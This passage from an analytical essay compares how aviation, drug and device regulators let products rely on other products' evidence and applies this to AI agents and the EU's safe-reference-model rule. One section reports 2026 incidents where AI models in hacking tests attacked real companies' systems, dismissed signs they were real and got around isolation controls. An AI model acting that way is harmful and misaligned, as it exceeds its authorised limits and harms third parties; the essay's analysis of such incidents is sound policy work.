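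A's clean year may also have depended on several parts working together, while its leak may have come from just one. If there were five such parts and B had an independent 80% chance of matching A on each, B would have a 33% chance of matching A on all five, but an 80% chance of matching it on the one that caused the leak. This argument doesn't always hold, because some safe behaviour comes from a single part, such as a hard limit on refunds, and some failures need several parts to go wrong at once.

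Rare failures also carry more information than successes. Suppose an agent is either bad, leaking once in 50,000 conversations, or good, leaking once in a million. A single leak multiplies the odds that it is bad by 20, and it would take about 158,000 conversations without a leak to cancel that out. A forecaster who applies the same rules to good and bad news will therefore revise her estimate much more after one leak than after a day without one.

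### The objection from the careful firm

Class warnings can punish a firm for a rival's mistakes. Even if B spent heavily on filters that A lacks, B's customers still have to pay for the extra checks, and some may choose a product without AI instead. B may see little reason to spend money on safety if its label will be the same as A's. Other firms may decide not to build new products in the class. A warning can also harm B by damaging the industry's reputation.

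The usual reply is that B can earn an exemption with its own data. In the example, B's agent needs to bring $p$ down from 21% to 10%. Clean conversations make the fault less likely according to

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{-n/50{,}000}$$

where $n$ is the number of conversations without a leak, and a sound agent is assumed never to leak. B's 5,000 test conversations lower $p$ only to 19%, even if B ran all of them after the model's update. It needs about 44,000, or more than four months of testing at its current rate. For a small firm, an exemption on these terms isn't worth much.

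A test aimed at the fault would be far quicker. If investigators find the kind of request that made A's agent leak, and faulty agents leak once in every 100 such requests, B needs to run only about 90 of them without a leak. The regulator can make a class warning fairer by publishing what triggered the failure and saying in advance which test result would lift the warning. B then has a reason to run the test, since passing would save each customer 30,000 dollars every three months.

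The regulator should keep some variations of the test secret, as with benchmarks, so that B can't train its agent just to pass. It should also set an end date for the warning, because a firm that gains from a rival's warning has no reason to ask the regulator to remove it.

Even with these protections, some careful firms will bear costs they did nothing to cause. That can be justified when the harm is serious and the regulator doesn't yet know which products could cause it, but much less easily once the regulator can tell the products apart with a cheap test.

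### AI models that entered real systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each reported that their models had entered outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. At first sight, the same failure at four developers looks like strong evidence about the whole industry.

All four companies had used the same contractor, Irregular, a startup that leading AI companies use to test their models, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular's exercises asked models to break into an invented company's systems and told them they had no internet access, but some of the test environments had it by mistake. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the cases at all four companies were part of the same issue, and concludes that the pattern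 was largely one problem at one supplier. But the cases happened at different times. Google's were in May, while Anthropic dates one of its own to January and others to April or later.

What the four developers shared determines which class a warning should cover.

| What caused the incidents | Class that the evidence applies to | What a warning should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| One contractor's mistake | Tests in that contractor's environments, for any client | A search of past test records for other cases |
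| The way developers and evaluators set up such tests | Tests of capable agents with weak isolation or unclear limits, whoever runs them | Better isolation, clear limits and live monitoring |
| The models' conduct | AI products whose models have the same tendencies | Tests for those tendencies, and safeguards in use |

#### The contractor

If Irregular's mistake explains everything, the class is quite small and doesn't include products in normal use. Firm B's agent would be outside it even if B rented a model from one of the four developers. If Irregular had tested another company's models, they would belong to the class even if they had nothing in common with the others.

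The case for warning those clients is strong. Suppose a client would spend $50,000 to search its old test records and would save $5 million by finding an unnoticed break-in early. A warning is worthwhile if the client has more than a 1% chance of being affected, and four clients have already reported cases. But Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that in August the company would not say whether other clients were affected. Google's case became public six weeks later.

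#### The test set-up

Two further cases don't fit the contractor explanation. The UK's AISI ran hacking exercises with internet access deliberately switched on, so that agents could fetch tools as a real attacker would. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the intended limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. The agents had a list of systems they could attack but no explicit rules for using the open internet, and AISI considers that omission a possible cause.

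In a separate case inside OpenAI, models got around the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this to both the models' conduct and the company's safeguards.

In their tests, Irregular, AISI and OpenAI all gave capable agents a hard hacking task with some of their usual safeguards off. The agents also had some route to the outside world, although in OpenAI's test they had to break through controls to use it. A warning about such tests would apply to government evaluators and developers' internal work as well as to Irregular, but not to B's agent in a shop.

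#### The models' conduct

The developers initially stressed how the tests were set up. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed the internet access on an error by its testing partner. Google said that Gemini had mistaken the real companies for authorised targets and had stopped once it worked out that they were real. Google did not regard this as misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic judged its cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

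Anthropic changed its mind in September, after a longer investigation and a fourth case. It now thinks that its models reasoned in a biased way, dismissing signs that the systems were real, and were reckless in pursuing the task. The revised view is more credible than the first because it is less flattering to the company and rests on experiments. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original run and made it clearer that the environment was real. The model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. When researchers added signs that it did not have permission, it went ahead much less often.

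So the set-up and the conduct both mattered. The probability of an incident is roughly

$$P(\text{incident}) = P(\text{open route}) \times P(\text{model attacks} \mid \text{open route})$$

Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened in properly isolated environments, where the first factor would have been zero. But fixing a test environment doesn't change the second factor, which is a property of the model and may persist when other firms use the model in their products.

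The four developers' reports are close to a single piece of evidence about how often test environments are left open by mistake, because one contractor built all the environments. The reports are more informative about conduct, since models from all four developers attacked at least once when faced with much the same temptation. But they don't show how often a typical model would attack, because public reports concentrate on the runs that went wrong, and a model that noticed the open connection and left it alone would not be reported. Anthropic found break-ins in six of the 141,006 runs in its first review, but that isn't a rate of bad conduct either, since many of the models may never have come across a real system.

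Conduct also seems to have varied too much for "models from leading developers" to be a good class. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. No one could have predicted that gap from the developer's name. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. Still, 30% is high enough to justify warning anyone who plans to use these models for hacking exercises without the usual safeguards.

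It is less clear whether the warning should apply to Firm B. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything, and the safeguards on its public products would give some protection. It tested one safeguard, which blocks dangerous actions by its coding agent, and found that it would have stopped two of the three main incidents. If the threshold for B's agent is 10%, as in the earlier example, "unlikely" could mean a probability above or below it. However, Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including some from real use. Some of the others came from tests meant to make models misbehave, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm.

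B could settle much of this itself. It could give its agent refund requests that the agent can't complete within its permissions, and count how often the agent tries to get around those permissions instead of passing the customer to a human. A low count would be a good reason to exempt B from a warning based on conduct, but not to exempt B's supplier from a warning about the supplier's test environments.

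#### Who would issue the warning

The regulator would probably have needed to issue two warnings in 2026. In late July the evidence justified an immediate warning to Irregular's clients. By September, Anthropic's new findings justified a second warning, about the models' conduct, to a different list of recipients. Waiting for a full explanation would have delayed the first warning too long, and the regulator would never have issued the second if it had treated July's explanation as final.

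The public learned about the cases one company at a time. Irregular told the developers in late July, and Google made its announcement on September 18. An OpenAI researcher said the industry had no common framework with explicit standards for disclosure (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A drug regulator that learned of a fault at a shared supplier could find out which firms bought from it. An AI regulator could do the same only if it had the right to see a testing contractor's client list and developers had to tell the regulator which models they had sent for testing and when.

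## Deciding when a product may be approved on another product's evidence

A weak connection between two products can justify a warning, but an approval needs a stronger one. Regulators of aircraft, drugs and medical devices let some products onto the market based partly on evidence about another product. The table compares three ways they do this in the United States.

| Route | What must be the same | Who may rely on the evidence | What ends the reliance |
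|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate for an aircraft | The design, apart from changes that the regulator has assessed | The certificate holder, for every copy, and firms with approval to modify the design | A very extensive change, which needs a new certificate |
| Generic drug | The active ingredient, the dose and the amount that reaches the blood | Any firm, once the original's legal protection has run out | A change that could alter blood levels, until the firm repeats the comparison |
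| Medical device cleared under section 510(k) | The intended use, with technology similar enough to raise no new kind of safety question | Any firm, including a rival | A major change to the device, until the firm makes a new comparison |

### Copies and changed versions of an aircraft

A type certificate is official approval of an aircraft design, and it covers every aircraft built to that design. For each later aircraft, the maker only has to show that it followed the design, without repeating the original test flights. A rival that makes an aircraft of the same size can't rely on those flights and has to meet the same published standards with its own evidence.

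Most new models are neither exact copies nor wholly new. When the FAA (2000), the American aviation regulator, rewrote its rules for changed aircraft, it cited a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more products with several changes to old ones. FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) adds that small changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original product. The changed product rule, set out in eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, works roughly like this:

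1. The applicant identifies the change and every area of the aircraft that it affects.
2. Those areas must meet the standards in force on the day of the application. Areas that the change doesn't affect can keep the older standards.
3. The affected areas may also keep older standards if the change isn't significant, or if the newer standards would be impractical or add little safety.
4. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold.

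eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires a new certificate if a change is so extensive that the applicant would have to show compliance almost from scratch.

The applicant does not have to be the original maker. A company that modifies another firm's approved aircraft design can apply for a supplemental type certificate, which covers its changes. Firm B would be in a similar position if it further trained the model that Firm A's agent runs on.

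### How the 737 MAX kept its approval

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. In March 2017 it approved the fourth generation, the 737 MAX, by amending that certificate. Two of the new aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

The FAA then asked a team from ten aviation authorities and NASA to review how it had certified the flight controls. The team's findings, in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), suggest that a careful rule about changes is not enough. Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule. It worked for separate changes, but it didn't adequately address their cumulative effects, how systems worked together, or how pilots would respond.

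The most important change was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing designed it for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, where it was much more aggressive. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The sensor system was unchanged from the previous 737, so under the rule it counted as an unaffected area that nobody had to reassess. But a false reading could now make MCAS push the nose down. Early accident reports suggested that both crashes involved an interaction between the sensor and MCAS, and the FAA (2021) put the use of a single sensor first on its list of safety issues.

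The reviewers recommended that applicants examine the areas *affecting* a change as well as the areas affected by it. Online shops could have a similar problem. Suppose B's agent reads customers' phone numbers from a database and passes them to the courier, so a wrong number causes a missed delivery. B then updates the agent so it can also text login codes to those numbers. The database is unchanged, but a fraudster who edits a phone number can now take over an account. If B retests only what it changed, it won't check who can edit phone numbers.

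Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls, but the crews in the two accidents did not respond that way. Boeing had removed the description of MCAS from a draft of the pilots' manual, so the FAA board that decides on training wasn't fully aware of what the software did. Boeing also didn't consistently update its safety analyses as the design of MCAS changed.

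The FAA was also poorly placed to notice. It had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing's own staff. The reviewers accept that delegation can be safe with proper oversight, but they found the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. An AI regulator that let developers decide which of their own updates were minor would run the same risk.

Reform has been slow. In its *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026), the FAA asks an advisory committee for guidance on judging changes at the level of the whole aircraft. Under a clearer test that the committee proposes in its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), the old assumptions would fail when a change adds or alters hazards so much that the applicant can't reuse the original approach to showing compliance. The committee's examples include a smaller minimum crew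 and a switch from piloted to unmanned flight. The closest change for a shop would be to stop having staff check large refunds, which could make A's old record irrelevant even if A's software stayed the same.

The FAA still approves new 737s as changed versions, and aircraft that share a certificate can share repairs as well as evidence. It certified the 737-10 in October 2026 through an amended type certificate (ATC News, *U.S. FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, largest member of 737 MAX family*, 2026). Boeing (2026) describes nearly 1,000 test flights and an improved angle sensor system that will become standard on the other MAX models too. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the approval also triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet.

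### Counting the whole fleet's engine failures

A type certificate depends mostly on tests and analysis, but one set of aviation rules gives a large role to experience in service. Under the FAA's definition, these rules cover flights by twin-engine aircraft that pass more than 60 minutes' flying time from an adequate airport. If one engine stops there, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the remaining engine.

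FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* gives the manufacturer three routes to approval. The first uses the combined record of all aircraft worldwide with the same airframe and engine. These aircraft must have at least 250,000 engine-hours in total, and their average rate of in-flight engine shutdowns over 12 months must not exceed a limit, which is stricter for aircraft that may fly further from an airport. The last column of the table gives the chance that the remaining engine also stops during the longest diversion, if it stops at the limiting rate and independently of the first engine.

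| Longest diversion allowed | Limit on shutdowns | Chance that the second engine stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 per 20,000 engine-hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 hours | 1 per 50,000 engine-hours | 1 in 17,000 |
| More than 3 hours (4 in this calculation) | 1 per 100,000 engine-hours | 1 in 25,000 |

An aircraft that only just meets the two-hour limit must also have a list of corrective actions that would bring it down to the three-hour limit.

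The rule counts the record of each combination of airframe and engine. Airframe makers often buy engines from another company, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX, and the same engine may behave differently on another aircraft. An agent's model may likewise behave differently in another harness, as the tests of GLM-5.3 in five harnesses showed, so a regulator who counted a model's record across all harnesses could be averaging very different products.

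Experience with another aircraft can still count in part. The FAA may accept fewer than 250,000 hours if there are compensating factors, which can include such experience, but the new aircraft's own hours must make up a "significant portion" of the total. The rule doesn't define "significant". Under an equivalent rule, if Firm B rented A's model, A's conversations could replace some of B's, but not all of them.

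Bad experience counts across a wider range of aircraft than good experience does. The applicant must also consider relevant problems with similar or identical equipment on other types of aircraft, as far as the information is reasonably available. Under the second route, which allows approval before the aircraft has any service record, this explicitly includes aircraft built by other firms. Under this route, the applicant must also identify what it did to prevent its own earlier aircraft's problems from recurring, test new technology, run a long trial of the engine installation and then take it apart, and fly test diversions on one engine. It can use good experience with other aircraft to support the engine design, but it must still do those tests. The third route combines most of these requirements with 15,000 engine-hours in service.

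The test is less demanding than it looks. An engine exactly at the strictest limit would average 2.5 shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours. An engine with twice that shutdown rate would average five, but would have about a 12% chance of having two or fewer and so appearing to pass. Even with no shutdowns, the rule of three would require 300,000 hours to show with 95% confidence that the engine was within the limit.

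The FAA partly makes up for this by continuing to track reliability after approval. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the reporting rule, manufacturers must normally report every month on the world fleet of each approved combination, and they must send airlines the service information needed to keep the shutdown rate within its limit. An aircraft approved before it has a service record needs a system for tracking problems through at least its first 250,000 engine-hours, and for longer if the shutdown rate is too high or unstable.

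Running such a scheme for AI agents would require better records than exist today. Whoever ran it would have to know which model version and harness each shop was using, count conversations as well as failures, and apply one definition of a leak. They would also have to check samples of conversations regularly, because leaks are easier to miss than engine shutdowns.

### Why another firm's drug trials can count

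Generic drugs are the clearest case in which one firm's evidence counts for a competitor's product. A generic contains the same active ingredient as an existing drug, and its maker doesn't repeat the large trials that showed the original to be safe and effective. The maker has to show that the generic delivers nearly the same amount of the ingredient to the blood, at nearly the same speed.

Volunteers typically take both products, some weeks or days apart, and researchers measure the drug in their blood over time. Two results matter most, the peak concentration and the total exposure. For each volunteer, let $d$ be the logarithm of the new product's result divided by the original's. With $n$ volunteers, an average $\bar{d}$ and a standard deviation $s$, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio is

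$$\exp\left(\bar{d} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $t$ comes from a standard statistical table. The whole interval must lie between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetrical for ratios, because if one product delivers 80% as much as another, the other delivers 125% as much as the first.

Suppose 24 volunteers take both products, the generic delivers 95% as much of the drug on average, and $s$ is 0.25. The interval runs from 87% to 104%, so the generic passes on this measure. If it delivered 86% on average, the interval would run from 79% to 94%, and the generic would fail even though 86% is within the limits. If it delivered 95% but the firm tested only six volunteers, the interval would run from 77% to 117%, and the generic would also fail. A firm therefore can't pass by running a study too small to find a difference.

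The test works because pharmacologists know that most drugs people swallow have to pass through the blood to take effect. If two products contain the same molecule and produce matching blood levels, there are few other ways their effects can differ, such as an allergy to a colouring in one of the tablets.

No known measure of AI agents serves the purpose that the blood level serves for drugs. Two agents with equal benchmark scores are more like two drugs with different molecules that lower blood pressure by the same amount in a trial. Regulators don't accept one drug's record on liver damage as evidence about the other just because the two lower blood pressure equally.

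Even for agents that share a model, failure counts are a much less efficient measure than blood levels, because every volunteer supplies a useful measurement while most conversations contain no failure. To fit a 90% interval for the ratio of two failure rates between 80% and 125%, a tester would need roughly 109 failures from each agent, even if the two observed rates were equal. That takes about 2,100 runs of each agent on a hard test that both fail 5% of the time, and nearly 11 million conversations with each for a leak that happens once in 100,000 conversations.

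### Chains of similar medical devices

Under the 510(k) route, named after a section of American law, a firm can get a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, but their technology can differ if the differences raise no new kind of safety question and the firm shows that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate can belong to a competitor, and it may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device.

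Relying on another product's evidence makes sense for a slightly longer surgical needle, where a new clinical trial would teach little. Problems arise when firms do this many times in a row. For example, one firm sells a hip implant with a small metal ball that turns in a plastic-lined cup. A second firm makes the ball larger. A third replaces the plastic lining with metal, citing another old implant that had a metal lining, and a fourth makes the cup shallower. Each firm can make a sensible comparison with what came before. But in the fourth implant, two large metal surfaces rub together at a new angle and may release particles into the patient's body. Good results in patients with the first implant provide no evidence about that risk.

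The differences can add up even when each one is too small to detect. Suppose 5% of patients need the first implant replaced within ten years, and each new version raises that rate by a tenth. After ten versions it is

$$5\% \times 1.1^{10} \approx 13\%$$

A trial would need about 31,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the first step, from 5% to 5.5%. A trial comparing the tenth version directly with the first would need about 200. So it can be safer and far cheaper to keep comparing new products with the original. Regulators normally require this of generic drugs, which are compared with the original drug and not with the latest generic. Otherwise, if five generics in a row each delivered 10% less than the last, the fifth would deliver only 59% of the original dose.

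Aircraft regulators are considering something similar. An international group of authorities wants the FAA to judge changes against a "reference type design", a version for which the manufacturer has shown that the whole aircraft meets an agreed set of standards. Small changes would then accumulate until they were extensive enough to require a new certificate. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee doesn't generally favour the idea, and it worries that tying the reference design to strict application dates could delay planned safety improvements, but it has proposed a compromise in case the FAA goes ahead.

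AI developers release new versions much faster than implant makers do, so a chain of approvals can grow long within a couple of years. Suppose a regulator lets each version of B's agent fail a difficult test up to two percentage points more often than the version before. An agent that started at 5% could reach 25% after ten updates without breaking the rule. The regulator should keep one fully tested version as the reference and compare each update with it. It should also record which approvals depend on which earlier ones, so that if investigators find a fault in the third version, they know to look for it in the fourth to tenth.

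Medical software adds another problem, because a written description of the technology can't always settle whether two products are equivalent. Suppose a program that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays serves as the predicate for a competitor's program. Both are neural networks that read the same kind of image for the same use, so their descriptions look alike. But one was trained on images from a large city hospital and the other on images from a few rural clinics, and they may miss different tumours. The regulator would need to run both programs on the same images, with enough from each type of hospital and scanner to reveal where they differ.

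### Identical, further-trained and separately trained models

Identical weights are the closest thing in AI to copies of a certified aircraft. They are easier to verify than copies of an aircraft, because anyone with both files can check that every number matches. If Firm B runs the same version of A's model, it can reasonably rely on tests of that model's knowledge and abilities. To rely on all of A's evidence, including its refund record, B would need practically a copy of A's product, with the same model, harness, permissions and human checks, in a similar kind of shop.

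A model that B has trained further is like a changed aircraft design, except that the areas affected by the change are much harder to identify. A mechanic who replaces an aircraft's seats can be fairly sure that the fuel pump still works. But further training can alter behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training data, as the experiments on subliminal learning showed. The exception for unaffected areas should therefore rarely apply to a model's behaviour. The Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted aircraft regulators to assume that a change affects the whole aircraft until the applicant shows otherwise, and that is a sensible starting point for AI models too.

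The original model's evidence is still useful. B can rerun the same tests instead of designing new ones, and start by looking for the original's known faults. It can also keep relying on parts that the training can't affect, such as a refund limit in the harness, provided the model hasn't gained a new way around them. How much B has to show again should depend on how much it changed the model. A little training on one shop's return policy is a modest change. Composer 2, which Cursor trained much more extensively, would be a strong candidate for the equivalent of a new type certificate.

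If B's model comes from a separate training run, the two products have no shared design and nothing that corresponds to the same molecule. A forecaster may still take Firm A's clean year into account when predicting how B's agent will perform, to the limited extent that the credibility formula allows. That record shouldn't replace any of the evidence B needs for approval, except perhaps for claims about what an equally capable agent with the same tools cannot do. The EU allows some comparisons between different models, under its own conditions. In most other cases, B should be treated like a rival aircraft maker, with access to the common standards and a duty to check its own product for problems already known from other firms' products.

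B could object that this protects established firms, because only A has had customers for a year and B can't get any without approval. The objection has some merit, particularly if B's agent is safer. The rules for twin-engine aircraft suggest a partial answer, which is to approve a product for less risky work first and extend the approval as the product builds its own record.

Suppose the regulator wants to be 95% confident that wrong refunds cost less than one cent per conversation on average. With a refund limit of 10 dollars, B must show that its agent pays a wrong refund in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. By the rule of three, that takes 3,000 conversations without a wrong refund. If B's 5,000 test conversations included no wrong refunds, B could launch at once with that limit. A limit of 100 dollars requires a rate below one in 10,000, which takes 30,000 conversations without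 a wrong refund. B would need 25,000 more, which would take ten weeks at its current pace of testing, or about nine days of real use if its agent were as busy as A's.

If B used the same model as A, the regulator might count A's conversations toward up to half of the 30,000, after checking that the two harnesses handle refunds the same way. B would then need 10,000 more of its own. If B's supplier later replaced the model, B should go back to the lower limit until the new combination had built up its own record.

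## Applying the European Union's rule on similarly safe models

The European Union has a rule on borrowed evidence specifically for AI models. It is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. The safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lets a firm skip some checks on a new model if it is about as safe as an accepted older one, called a safe reference model.

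### Who has to follow the Code

The Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although following the Code isn't conclusive proof, and companies may show compliance in other ways. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list.

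The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* states that the drafters assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models. These companies must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over the model, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.

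The chapter leaves out most of what a shop worries about, because it covers models rather than the products that firms build from them, and because a leak of some customers' addresses is not a systemic risk. If Firm B only rented a model, it would have no duties under the chapter. So suppose that Firms A and B have each developed their own large model, and that B wants to compare its model with A's on the risk of cyberattacks.

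No regulator has to approve B's model before release. B decides whether the risks are acceptable and normally sends its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the day of release. Since August 2, 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and request corrections (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can also restrict access to a model and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or 15 million euros.

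The Office has begun to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But it has few people to check the answers. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. The chairs of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the Office's safety unit.

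### What the two models must satisfy

B has to make the comparison separately for each risk, so its model could be similarly safe for cyberattacks but not for manipulation. A's model can be a safe reference model if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed the Code's full risk process. In that process, the developer identifies the risks, analyses them and judges them acceptable, adding safeguards if necessary. The AI Office must also have received the developer's report.
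2. B has "sufficient visibility" into its architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards and affordances, meaning roughly the tools and access it has.
3. B has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

B's own model then has to meet three more:

1. After looking for risks, B does not foresee a materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
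2. On relevant light benchmarks, meaning quick tests, the new model's scores are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. B may ignore a minor increase in capability that doesn't materially raise the risk.
3. B knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk is higher.

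Copies of the Code describe the benchmarks differently. The version above does not define "relevant", while the Future of Life Institute's copy specifies tests of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk. Zacherl (2025) has the same narrower wording in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial web edition by one of the vice-chairs, but notes that the official PDFs take precedence.

B must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and for what it doesn't know about A's model. The Code doesn't say how wide, but a simple calculation suggests that it matters. Suppose both models solve about half of 200 hacking tasks. If their successes are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of

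$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} = 0.05$$

or five percentage points. To be 95% confident that its model is no more capable, B would need to score about eight points below A. With 2,000 tasks, it would need to score less than three points below. Models often fail on the same tasks, which would make the required gaps smaller.

The word "all" makes the test even stricter. If the two models were equally capable and B ran ten independent benchmarks, B's model would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring no higher than the reference model on every one. If B could ignore any excess of up to one standard error, the chance would still be about 18%. In practice, the condition suits a model that is clearly weaker than its reference model.

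### What the status spares a firm

A similarly safe model gets relief from four duties.

| Duty | Relief |
|---|---|
| Have independent evaluators test the model for the risk before release | The firm's own tests are enough |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | The firm need not give this access |
| Update the AI Office at least every six months on its most capable models | The firm can skip these regular updates if the status covers every risk it has identified |
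| Publish a summary of the model's safety report, if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk | The firm need not publish one |

A firm also doesn't have to publish a summary of its general safety framework if all its models have the status.

B would still have to test its own model, monitor it after release and report serious incidents. In its report to the AI Office, it would have to justify its claim to meet each condition and explain why it used no outside evaluator. The rule therefore gives B much less relief than a generic drug maker gets, because A's evidence never replaces B's own basic tests.

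But the relief mostly removes checks by outsiders, who would be most likely to notice if B made a bad comparison. B's staff choose the relevant benchmarks, run them and judge whether any difference between the models matters. Martino Lena similarly criticizes EU enforcement in general, arguing that it depends partly on companies' own criteria, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation. It would be safer to spare B some repetitive internal work and keep a short outside test of whether the two models are alike.

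### Firm B and a closed model

Suppose A keeps its model's weights secret and customers use the model over the internet. A released it in early 2026 after completing the full process. B reads A's published summary, buys access and runs the benchmarks.

The table compares this case with one in which anyone can download A's weights.

| Condition | A's model is closed | A's weights are open |
|---|---|---|
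| Full process or early release | Met, if A or its summary confirms it | Met on the same terms |
| Sufficient visibility | Probably not met without A's help | Possibly met |
| No other grounds for concern | B knows mainly about public incidents | B can also test the model for hidden faults |
| No different route to harm | B can partly judge this from its own model | B can compare both models directly |
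| Scores no higher | A's filters may distort its score | B can run both models without filters |
| No known difference that raises the risk | B can't compare most of the safeguards or training | B can compare behaviour, but perhaps not training data |

With a closed model, the main obstacle is limited visibility. The Code presumes visibility for a firm's own models and for models about which the firm has all the information needed to complete the full process, including the weights. B has neither the weights nor A's internal test results. It could still argue that it knows enough, but it would need a wide margin to cover what it doesn't know.

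If A's filters make its model refuse half of the hacking tasks, the score will understate the model's capability, and B's model will have to be weaker than A's really is to qualify as similarly safe. That would make the capability comparison more cautious, but B still wouldn't know whether its own filters are as good as A's. B also has to compare a single version of each model, so it can't combine A's January safety report with benchmark scores from an updated model in March.

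B could solve most of this if A agreed to share the weights and test records in confidence. The Code encourages companies to share information about systemic risks, but doesn't oblige A to help a competitor. Without such an agreement, B would have little chance of showing that it meets the conditions.

### Firm B and a model with open weights

Open weights help a lot because B can run A's model in its own harness, remove external filters, and count how often each model attacks a system when its instructions forbid that. B can also be sure that A won't change the version it tested.

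A's weights don't automatically give B the presumption of visibility, because B would also need other information. The developer's report has to describe the training method and data, for example, and evaluators should get relevant training data and past test results where appropriate. A may have published none of these. Even the full training data might not reveal every habit, as the experiments on subliminal learning showed.

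B's case would be strongest for cyberattacks by malicious users. If A's open model can't plan a large attack and B's model is clearly worse at hacking, B's model will probably add little to the danger, especially if B keeps it behind filters that downloaded copies of A's model don't have. A regulator should be much slower to accept B's comparison for loss of control, because B would need to know how each model behaves when nobody tells it to do harm.

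If B had further trained A's model instead of building a separate one, the two models would have the same architecture, but the extra training would be a known difference. B would have to show that the difference didn't materially raise the risk.

Whether an open model qualifies as a reference also depends on its history. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 for Composer 2, and Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, isn't on the Commission's list of signatories. A model that Moonshot released after the Code's publication would qualify only if Moonshot had followed the full process anyway and sent the AI Office its report. B can't complete A's side of the process by downloading the weights.

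A separate exemption is easier for B to use because B doesn't need to know about the other model's training or propensities. A firm doesn't have to meet the chapter's security requirements, which are meant to stop thieves and others from getting hold of a model, if its model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. Comparing only capability seems roughly right, because the danger from theft depends mainly on capability and a thief gains little by stealing a weak model when a stronger one is free.

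### Whether comparisons can form a chain

Medical device makers can compare each new device with the last one, which lets small differences build up. The Code seems designed to prevent this, because a new reference model must have completed the full process. If B's model skipped outside evaluation by relying on A's, a third firm shouldn't be able to rely on B's.

The wording isn't quite conclusive. The Code describes the full process as identifying risks, analysing them, judging whether they are acceptable and adding safeguards if they aren't. It requires this before every release, so B could argue that its model went through every step and skipped only what the Code allowed. But if B's reference model loses its status and B can't find another, B must complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the process. That implies that B hadn't completed the full process before. The Code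 is also meant to be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks, which favours the stricter reading. The AI Office could settle this with a sentence of guidance.

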